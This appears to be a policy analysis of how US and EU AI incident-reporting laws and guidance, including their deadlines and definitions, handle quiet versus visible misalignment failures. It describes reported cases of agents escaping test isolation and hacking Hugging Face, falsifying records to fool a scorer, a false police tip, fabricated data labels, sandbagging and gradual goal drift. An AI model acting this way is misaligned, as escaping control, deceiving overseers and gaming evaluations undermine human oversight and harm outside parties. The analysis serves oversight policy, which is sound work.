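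| Failure rate rising from 0.1% to 0.2% | 19 hours at 10,000 reviewed sessions a day, 16 days at 500 | Calculated, for a reviewer who makes no mistakes |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Hours to days, if someone tracks the share that cheat | Judgement: Vaid measured the spread, not how fast staff notice it |
| Targeted sabotage | Days if code review catches it, otherwise months | Judgement |
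| Diffuse sandbagging | Months, possibly never | Judgement, in line with Anthropic's "weak" rating |

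## Which failures must be reported and when the clock starts

A developer would have no duty to report most of the failures in the table above, even if it noticed them on the day they began. The American state laws cover injuries, catastrophes and one narrow kind of deception, and the EU's definition covers serious harm. Federal guidance from October 2026 includes agents that overstep their limits without harming anyone, but it is voluntary.

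### What counts as an incident under the state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
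- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, under further conditions

New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evading the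 control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are uneven. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person is hurt, but if nobody is hurt, it must report only if the damage is enormous. An agent that destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data would probably fall outside the definition unless it had also deceived its developer.

In September 2025, during the bill's last weeks, legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Before that, an escape that hurt nobody could apparently have counted as an incident.

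The 24-hour emergency rule has the same limits, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a strict reading, the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident. So if an agent has escaped and might hurt someone within the hour, but hasn't yet, the rule applies only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

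### What the deception clause requires

Of the four kinds of reportable incident, only deception requires no actual harm. Most misalignment incidents could therefore become reportable only through the deception clause, but its conditions exclude many of them.

The clause applies only if the model deceives its own developer. In AISI's July test, an agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, but the clause wouldn't cover that deception because the maintainer was an outsider.

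The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". An agent that claims to have run tests it skipped has deceived its developer, but if the tests were for a billing system, it hasn't obviously subverted any control. The same lie about tests for software that monitors other models comes much closer to meeting this requirement.

The clause excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Apollo was testing for deception when it found that Astra falsified data labels in a simulated research task, so that finding is not reportable. The exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise the developers that test most carefully would file the most reports. It is less clear whether it covers deception that appears in a test for something else, such as hacking.

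Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met this condition, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They add that greater hacking ability raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models.

The evidence that emerged in August makes the other conditions somewhat easier to meet. OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet", which is close to the language of the clause. But the law requires deception that subverts controls or monitoring, and the models got around those controls by hacking. The clearest deception was in the records that some agents falsified to fool the automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as a control or as monitoring. OpenAI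 could say that a scorer only measures performance. A regulator could reply that developers use scores on hacking tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false score weakens their oversight.

One could also reasonably argue that the breach met the risk condition. The clause requires evidence of increased risk, which can exist without a catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both behaviours appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, although the breach fell short of the scale that the definition requires.

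Even so, Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions, and California officials ruled this one out. The public can't check whether any developer filed a report anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, which may show whether companies have been reporting events that nobody else heard about.

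### Broader definitions in Washington

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's catastrophe and deception categories almost unchanged but drops the injury condition from the other two. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model, even if nobody was hurt.

The Hugging Face breach would probably count as loss of control, but this is open to argument because "loss of control" isn't among the 22 terms the bill defines. On one reading, OpenAI lost control of its agents for more than eleven days, from their return to the internet on 8 July until responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI could argue that it was able to stop them at any time and didn't know it needed to. On that reading, a developer that failed to notice a rogue agent would not have lost control of it, which seems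 strange.

The bill would also penalise lateness more heavily than the state laws. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November, four months after the bill was introduced, that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

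The federal guidance covers more than the bill does. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. Such an incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

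"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent follows malicious instructions that an outsider planted on a web page, the guidance doesn't treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This is nearly the same as the definition of a misalignment incident, apart from the requirement that the actions be significant.

A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident. Under the guidance, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident targets some system or information. The takeover of an internal service by OpenAI's agents in June was both. Responders treated it only as a security breach. A company that used the federal definitions would have had a reason to examine the agents as well.

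Some of the guidance's examples don't involve hacking, such as unauthorised financial transactions or messages to outsiders. Hoefer thinks Anthropic's accidental visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The guidance also gives the example of an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. Anthropic's three intrusions could therefore still count as control incidents, even though the company first explained them mainly as the result of a badly configured test.

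The guidance defines near misses separately, as events that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An agent's escape onto the internet is therefore an incident even if it harms nobody, while an escape that almost succeeded would be a near miss.

The definition depends heavily on the word "significant". Under the guidance, companies should set their own criteria and severity scores, with further work on the scores left for later. Until there is a common scale, two companies could classify the same event differently, which is the problem the Frontier Model Forum expects from broad definitions.

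The federal definition could still gain some legal force. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's new office may accept compliance with a designated federal law or guidance document in place of some of the state's reporting duties. California may also designate federal documents that meet certain conditions. It is unclear whether a set of voluntary practices would qualify.

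### The EU's definition

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident starts from the harm. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
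- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Unlike California's definition, the EU's has no billion-dollar threshold, so it could cover an agent's destruction of $50 million of property. But it has no deception clause, so if a developer caught a model subverting its monitoring before any harm resulted, the event could be reportable in California and not in the EU.

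Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably doesn't cover it, because the breach caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the code of practice also covers serious breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding and the code is voluntary. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

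Euractiv's article on the RubyGems incident says the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an event has to be to require a report. A company in doubt has some reason to report anyway because, according to act legal, the Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The EU inquiry and the question of testing

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

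Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives a fuller account of the Euronews report. The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office has not announced that either company broke the law.

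The companies' best defence may be that the agents were still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

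The official's position is sensible as policy, since the people affected don't care whether a model was officially on the market, but it is harder to justify under the law. Scannell says the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. If he is right, the Commission is extending the text to cover a problem it wasn't written for. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that no released model was involved.

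Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation would leave out many quiet failures. The Act would still not cover a model that misled its developer during testing but never affected anything outside the company. It also would not cover an escape that affected only people outside the EU, unless the Commission could show some effect on the European market.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, discussed the incidents with EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen in October. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

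### What starts the clock

A deadline that runs from an incident is easily confused with one that runs from its discovery. The opening summary of the committee analysis of SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "the incident", but the analysis's description of the bill's provisions gives them 15 days from discovering it. For the earliest of Anthropic's intrusions, a deadline counted from the incident would have passed more than two months before anyone at the company knew about the intrusion.

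| Rule | What starts the clock | If staff misread an alert | Can the first report be incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | The clock probably starts when someone understands it | Yes, and the developer may amend it |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | The clock may already be running | Yes, and the developer may amend it |
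| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief | Probably as in New York | Yes, since a brief summary is enough |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Facts that support a reasonable belief | The clock may already be running | Yes, and the developer may amend it |
| EU code of practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved | The clock probably starts when the company connects its model to the incident | Yes, the root cause can wait |
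| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of the incident | Depends on what counts as awareness | Yes |

New York's rule is stricter than California's because the clock starts once a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if the company hasn't concluded that one has. If an analyst has those facts and wrongly dismisses them, the company has still learned them. Under California's rule, the company could argue that it had discovered only an odd log entry at that point and didn't discover the incident until later.

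When the clock starts depends on the kind of mistake the analyst made. Suppose an agent has disabled a safety check and lied about it. If the analyst sees both actions and decides they aren't important, New York's clock may well start that day. If the alert shows only a failed process, and the analyst reasonably takes it for a bug, the company doesn't yet have the facts. Most disputes will probably fall between these cases, with the evidence on file but spread across several alerts.

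It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the clock. In July, OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board while the leaders responsible for incident response did not. American courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as the company's knowledge, which would favour counting from when the responders found out. The case is harder when an AI monitor raises a flag that no one opens, because the company's software has recorded the facts but it would be odd to say that anyone has learned them.

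Under New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour clock can start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but the 24-hour clock for emergencies starts only when the developer "discovers" an imminent danger. A company that misread an alert could be late with its ordinary report before the 24-hour limit for warning the police had started. That seems the wrong way round, though the 72-hour duty would still apply.

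In Europe, the code's clock starts when a company connects its agent to the harm. Before then, the company may know that its agent did something strange but not that anyone was harmed, or it may hear about the harm without knowing that its agent was responsible. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, it knew about the harm but not its agent's role, so the clock would not have started until it made the connection three days later. For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*.

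Article 55, the legal duty behind the code, requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. A regulator could argue that a company that repeatedly misread its alerts had failed to keep track, even if it reported each incident promptly after recognizing it. This may be the best legal basis in any of the rules for addressing recognition lag, but it applies only to events that turn out to be serious incidents.

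California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect an honest mistake in an early report. But California and New York allow amendments without requiring them. If Anthropic had filed a report in July that blamed the test setup, those provisions would not have required it to send the new explanation in September.

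### Two dates for the Hugging Face breach

The starting date matters far more in this case than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. The table assumes a law required a report and counts from two possible dates.

| Clock starts | 72 hours ends | 15 days ends |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity | 30 June, 11 days before agents first took Hugging Face's data | 12 July, the day after they first took it |
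| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | 23 July, 10 days after the attack ended | 4 August, 22 days after it ended |

If the clock started on 20 July, OpenAI could easily have met either deadline, or the European code's five-day deadline, which would have fallen on 25 July. None of these deadlines could have helped prevent the attack.

If the clock starts on 27 June, the length of the deadline matters. A report within 72 hours could have reached an authority while there was still time to ask why the test was continuing. But a company that used all 15 days could have filed while the attack was under way.

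But on 27 June, there was no breach of Hugging Face to report. Staff had seen agents exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's own network. That was probably a control incident under the federal guidance and might have been loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but it didn't meet the state definitions as they are usually read. New York's stricter trigger would not have helped, because a developer can't form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred when the facts it has don't amount to one. To get an early report, a law needs both a trigger that early evidence can meet and a definition that covers what the evidence shows.

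### How the rules apply to four cases

The judgements in this table are readings of the definitions, and no court or regulator has settled most of them. The third case is the invented one in which an agent lies about testing software that monitors other models. The fourth is the invented refund agent that gradually refuses more valid claims.

| Case | State laws | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU definition | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
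|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable, as loss of control | Disputed | Control incident |
| False police tip | Not reportable | Probably not | Not reportable | Control incident if "significant" |
| Model deceives its developer in ordinary work | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same condition, unless it also counts as loss of control | Not reportable without serious harm | Control incident if "significant" |
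| Slow goal drift | Not reportable without injury or catastrophe | Probably not | Only if serious harm follows | Unclear |

The false tip doesn't meet the state definitions, because it injured nobody and deceived the police instead of Anthropic. The law also may not cover the model that sent it, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's small models and may fall below the computing threshold for a frontier model. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. The federal guidance fits the tip much better, since it lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. Anthropic could still argue that the message wasn't significant because a spam filter caught it.

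In the deception case, the developer may have to decide whether to report the incident before it has run the experiments needed to establish intent, because New York requires only a reasonable belief, not proof. If the agent had the correct information when it wrote the false report, and the lie weakened the developer's monitoring, the developer could miss the deadline by waiting for the experiments. It would still have to judge how much evidence of catastrophic risk the lie provides, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

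Goal drift fits the rules worst. The state laws count catastrophic damage from "a single incident", and the federal guidance describes "an occurrence", but the refund agent makes thousands of small decisions that nobody would report individually. In the EU, the company might have to report if the refusals discriminated unlawfully or the customers' combined losses amounted to serious harm to property. Even then, it would be hard to say when the company became aware, because staff would see only a handful of apparent mistakes until they had reviewed enough sessions to notice the trend.

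Regular reports may suit such failures better than a deadline that starts with an event. Large developers in California already have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their published frameworks must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer could describe a worrying trend in one of these summaries without deciding which day it became an incident. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting partly because it reduces the pressure to rush risk assessments before a release. But the current duty covers only catastrophic risk, so it would still leave out the refund agent.

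### What may change in California

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom, whose term ends in January, released wide-ranging policy recommendations on AI risks. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) leads with a proposal for stopping dangerous releases. These are only recommendations, so SB 53's definition and 15-day deadline remain in force.

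California's routine process for updating the law won't necessarily fix the definition of an incident either. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident". The department could therefore propose changing which companies must report, but legislators would have to act on their own initiative to change which failures count.

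## Whether short deadlines favour visible failures

None of the deadlines starts until the company has discovered the incident or has reason to believe it happened. A developer that takes a year to discover a quiet failure therefore gets the same 72 hours to report it as one that notices a break-in within minutes. Because late discovery breaks no deadline, the deadline itself gives a company no reason to focus on one kind of failure over another. Any bias towards visible failures would have to come from how companies adapt to the deadline. For example, a developer with only 72 hours to report might concentrate on failures that are easy to recognise, such as break-ins, and leave out deception, goal drift and subtle sabotage.

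### How companies could adapt

Short deadlines could lead a company to buy the wrong detectors. A network alert comes with a time, a machine and an address, and staff can write a short report from it in an afternoon. A hint that an agent's work has become slightly worse takes weeks to check and may not lead to a report. If managers judge a safety team by whether its reports go in on time, the team will be tempted to spend its budget on network alerts.

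Companies can also delay the formal finding, which California's rule arguably allows. They can investigate a possible deception for much longer than a break-in because there is real doubt about whether it was deception. New York's reasonable-belief trigger gives them less room to delay.

Staff may file an unclear case as a bug. Suppose that after three days an engineer knows that an agent wrote a false test report but has no evidence about why. Reporting the case means telling a state authority that a model may have deceived its developer, and lawyers will want to review the wording carefully. The engineer can close it as a bug in a minute, and probably nobody will reopen it.

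A company may avoid searching its old logs because a search can turn up several incidents at once, each with its own deadline and evidence of what the company should have noticed earlier.

Urgent cases could also use up the reviewers' time. A team with 200 hours a week that spends 10 hours on each urgent case can handle 15 and still complete a 40-hour investigation of a possible deception. With 20 urgent cases, it has no time for the investigation, even if most of those cases turn out to be trivial.

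Most of these temptations come from having to report at all, and would be about as strong with a 60-day deadline. A company that avoids searching its logs is worried about what it would have to disclose, whether it has three days or fifteen. The deadline's length matters more for unclear cases and for reviewers' time. A three-day investigation like Apollo's tests of Astra would use up an entire 72-hour deadline.

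A short deadline could even help with unclear cases. Given two weeks, a company has time to persuade itself of a harmless explanation. If it must send a first notice within three days, the authority hears about the case while the explanation is still uncertain, provided that the legal definition covers events the company doesn't yet understand.

### How much of the gap comes from the deadline

Suppose that in one year AI models produce 100 visible failures and 100 quiet ones. Developers discover 90% of the visible failures and 10% of the quiet ones. Of the failures they discover, they judge 50% of the visible ones and 20% of the quiet ones to be reportable.

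- Visible: 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 reports
- Quiet: 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 reports

Even with no deadline in the calculation, about 96% of the reports concern visible failures, although quiet failures are just as common. Developers are 9 times as likely to discover visible failures and, after discovery, 2.5 times as likely to judge them reportable, so visible failures lead to 22.5 times as many reports.

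The table shows what happens if a deadline makes things worse, and what happens if detection or the definition improves instead.

| Assumption | Visible reports | Quiet reports | Share about visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 2 | 96% |
| The deadline leads staff to file half the reportable quiet cases as bugs | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| The deadline shifts spending, so developers discover 95% of visible failures and 5% of quiet ones | 47.5 | 1 | 98% |
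| No deadline effect, and developers judge 50% of discovered quiet failures reportable | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| No deadline effect, and developers discover 90% of quiet failures | 45 | 18 | 71% |
| No deadline effect, and quiet failures match visible ones on both counts | 45 | 45 | 50% |

Even a strong deadline effect raises visible failures' share of reports only from 96% to 98%, because nearly all quiet failures already go undetected or fall outside the reporting definition. But it halves the number of reports of quiet failures, which is a real loss to an authority trying to learn about deception from two cases a year. The authority might not notice the loss, because even without the deadline effect it would receive one or none in about 40% of years by chance.

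The damage would grow as monitoring improves. If developers discovered half of all quiet failures, they would send 10 reports about them. A deadline that halved this number would deprive the authority of five reports instead of one.

### What happened under the 72-hour rule for data breaches

The percentages in the example are invented, so the example can't show whether companies adapt to deadlines in these ways. The best evidence would be a comparison of short and long deadlines for the same kind of event. Evidence from data protection, medicine and aviation is less direct, but those fields have had reporting systems for much longer than AI has.

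EU law gives organisations 72 hours to notify their regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach, and Britain has kept the rule. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 valid notifications in 2025. Almost half concerned correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* says that 55% of breaches carried low or no risk.

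British figures look similar. Of 2,970 incidents in the first quarter of 2024, 73% involved no cyberattack and half affected fewer than ten people, according to the law firm Chubb Bulleid. The most common type was an email to the wrong person. In 2018, a few months after the rule took effect, a senior official at the British regulator complained that many reports were incomplete and many organisations were over-reporting (ITPro's *Companies “over-reporting” data breaches as ICO takes 500 calls per week*).

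A misdirected email is a highly visible failure, because the sender or recipient often notices it quickly and nobody has to investigate a motive. These figures are therefore consistent with the deadline favouring visible failures, but also with misdirected emails being the most common kind of breach, which they may well be. Regulators can't tell which explanation is right because they have no count of the breaches that nobody discovered.

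The deadline may also have put little pressure on organisations. Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO* found that organisations missed the 72-hour deadline for 37% of the 32,541 breaches they had reported in Britain since 2019. The regulator had fined none of them for lateness.

### What happened under the 15-day rule for medicines

In the United States, a drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of hearing about the case. A side effect is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) describes a study by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic of more than 1.6 million of these reports.

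Drug companies were late in sending the FDA 13% of reports about deaths, compared with 9.9% of all reports, according to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015). This doesn't fit a simple bias towards visible failures, since few outcomes are more visible than a death. A better explanation may be that companies are slowest when a report could harm them most. They may also have spent longer checking reports of deaths, although the FDA asks them only to forward the information, not to judge the cause.

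The study shows that a drug company can avoid a short deadline by rating a case as not serious or by misstating the date when it received the report. The FDA has sent companies letters complaining of both. Because the study relied on the companies' own dates and ratings, it couldn't measure how often they did this. An AI developer could do much the same by filing deception as a bug or by delaying the formal finding.

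Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, come closest to comparing visible and quiet failures. They chose three side effects already on the drug's label when it went on sale and three that the FDA warned about only later. They checked the FDA's database every three months for a statistical signal, an unusually high number of reports linking the drug to the side effect.

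| | Known side effects | Unknown side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Time from sale to first signal | 2 to 10 months | 18 to 44 months |
| Median time from the patient's reaction to the FDA report | 99 to 125.5 days | 173 to 327.5 days before the FDA's warning |
| The same median after the FDA's warning | Not applicable | 16 to 87 days |

The 15-day rule is aimed at unexpected side effects, yet reports of these arrived much later than reports of known ones. Most of the delay came before the company's deadline started, while patients and doctors had not yet connected the illness with the drug. After the FDA issued a warning, the median delay for severe liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin fell from 327.5 days to 16. The deadline had not changed, but people now knew what to look for. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led other AI developers to go back through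 their logs.

Hashiguchi and colleagues also calculated that if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the patient's reaction, the signals for the unknown side effects would have appeared between 7 and 41 months earlier. A legal deadline that starts when a company hears of a case could not have achieved this.

The study covers only six drugs, all with heavy media coverage, and the telithromycin result rests on just 28 reports. But the delay fell for all three drugs after a warning, and other research suggests that most of the loss happens before the deadline starts. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors and patients who never send a report probably account for most of this under-reporting.

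Experience with drug trials supports the concern about reviewers' time. Companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction in a trial, or 7 if the patient died. One FDA office received an average of 17,686 such reports a year between 2006 and 2014. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes an audit of 160 reports that companies submitted in 2015, in which 86% were uninformative or did not meet the criteria. More than half described side effects the company already expected. A 2010 rule meant to reduce the number of reports was followed by a slight increase.

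The officials who ran the audit blamed fear of liability, unclear thresholds and differences between countries' rules, not the deadline. Drug companies report too much because omitting a report is riskier for them than filing a pointless one. AI developers currently have the opposite incentive, since reporting attracts attention and the state definitions are narrow enough that they can defend not reporting.

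### Where the comparisons fail

In American aviation, a pilot who nearly makes a serious mistake may leave no damage or record, but the pilot knows about it and can report it to NASA's confidential system. Nobody counts the near misses that pilots don't report, so we can't tell how far the system's protections have changed the mix of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Voluntary channels suit events that no threshold describes well.

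A quiet AI failure may have no witness like the pilot. The nearest equivalent is an employee who closed an alert and later had doubts. Protecting that employee could improve reporting of failures that someone has half noticed, but it wouldn't help with those nobody has seen.

An AI developer has more opportunities to skew the result than a drug company does, because it chooses the detectors, interprets the alerts and files the report, whereas drug companies mostly pass on what doctors and patients tell them. Medicine regulators can also look for patterns across millions of reports, while an authority that receives a few AI reports a year must take each one more or less as the company describes it. However, an AI developer can keep a full log and rerun a session thousands of times, which a drug company can't do with a patient.

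A more direct test begins in January 2027, when New York's 72-hour rule will operate alongside California's 15-day rule, with the same definition of an incident. The comparison will be imperfect because the same large companies will report to both states and may work to the shorter deadline, New York's trigger is stricter, and so few events qualify that a difference would be hard to see.

### Remedies inside the company

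Staged reports, with a short notice first and a fuller report later, would reduce the pressure to file unclear cases as bugs. Arnold and Llerena list the questions they would want answered about the Hugging Face breach, including how OpenAI detected it, how long that took and whether staff had seen similar incidents before. If companies had to answer these questions in the fuller report, the authority would at least see when detection had been slow. The drawbacks are more paperwork and a risk that companies make the first notice too vague to use.

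Arnold and Llerena would also base the duty on what a report could teach the authority. Companies would have to report unexpected behaviour and evidence that safety measures had failed. Regulators could stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well. This approach would favour quiet failures and might avoid the reports of expected side effects that swamped the FDA. But a company would have to decide what counts as unexpected, and one that had seen a behaviour many times in private could call it routine.

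Adding near misses, as GovAI proposes, would widen the definition without improving detection. In the worked example, if developers had to report everything they discovered, the authority would receive 90 reports of visible failures and 10 of quiet ones. That is five times as many reports of quiet failures as before, but the authority's total workload would more than double. Hoefer argues that near misses are useful in bulk because they show which controls repeatedly come close to failing. The authority would need enough staff to look for those patterns.

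An AI developer could address detection directly by searching its logs every quarter and updating the search after each incident that another company discloses. If these searches raised the share of quiet failures it discovered in the example from 10% to 30%, the authority would receive six reports of quiet failures instead of two. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* describes a precedent in drug regulation. The FDA's 2010 rule put more weight on analysing cases together, and in its December 2025 guidance the agency expects companies to review accumulating safety data promptly and systematically.

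Such searches take a lot of computing power and require companies to keep users' sessions for longer, which reduces privacy. They could also uncover many incidents at once. A law could allow more time to report failures found by a scheduled search, so that companies aren't discouraged from searching. It would then need to stop companies from gaining the extra time by ignoring a live alert until the next search.

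If companies published how much activity they monitor, their numbers of reports would be easier to interpret. Suppose two developers have the same number of failures, but one monitors 10% of its agents' work and the other monitors 90%. With equally good monitors, the second will find nine times as many failures and look far worse. Companies would have to break the figures down by type of work, since a high overall figure, like OpenAI's in March, can leave out research runs. The figures would be easy to produce, but they wouldn't show how many failures the monitor misses in the work it reads.

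Planted test incidents can measure that for both people and monitors. A company could place a realistic deceptive session in its logs without warning the staff on duty, then record when the monitor flagged it, when someone understood it and whether anyone called it a bug. Twenty tests would give only a rough estimate. If staff recognised two, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 32%, but that would be enough to distinguish a company that finds about 10% of quiet failures from one that finds 90%. The tests use up reviewers' time, though, and staff who see them often may start to assume that every strange alert is a drill.

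Legal protection affects whether a company reports an incident it has found. The drug trials show that fear of liability can lead companies to report too much when staying silent is riskier than reporting, so the protection has to make reporting safer than staying silent without making it free of consequences. It would help most with incidents that a company finds by searching its own logs, because it could most easily have ignored those.

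### Reports from outside the developers

In a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang argue that New York relies too heavily on developers and that its RAISE Act gives some companies and other actors a reason to avoid reporting. They want cheaper ways to report and strong standards for recording and limiting conflicts of interest.

Matias and Zhang would also collect reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. When a business runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer has little chance of observing failures. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, so a system that collects reports only from developers of the largest models will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang would base the reporting duty on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it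 works, rather than on the computing power used in training.

The researchers who studied late drug reports similarly suggest encouraging more doctors and patients to report directly to the FDA, which would bypass the companies' delays. Such reports made up only 5% of the total, according to Psychiatric News. In data protection, almost a third of breach reports to the British regulator already came from outsiders, according to a survey by the storage company Apricorn (Kelly, in *Almost one-third of data breaches reported to ICO came from outsiders*), although a vendor's survey is weak evidence.

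Outside reports could reveal some quiet failures that look trivial one at a time. Medicine regulators use a measure called the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about one drug that mention a particular side effect, and *b* is the number of other reports about that drug. The numbers *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Under one common rule, the result counts as a signal if the ratio is above 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it.

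The same calculation would work for the agent that gradually refuses more valid refund claims. Suppose 30 of the 200 complaints about that agent in a public database (15%) concern wrongful refusals, compared with 500 of the 10,000 complaints about other agents (5%). The ratio is 3, which passes the test even though no single customer knew about the trend. News coverage could produce the same pattern by encouraging complaints, so a signal is only a reason to investigate. Customer complaints also can't reveal problems with an agent that works only inside a developer's own systems, because customers never deal with it.

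### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work within a company can see those internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before any model was finished, so the usual tests just before release could not have caught it. Embedded evaluators could also reopen alerts that staff had closed as bugs, which no other outsider can do.

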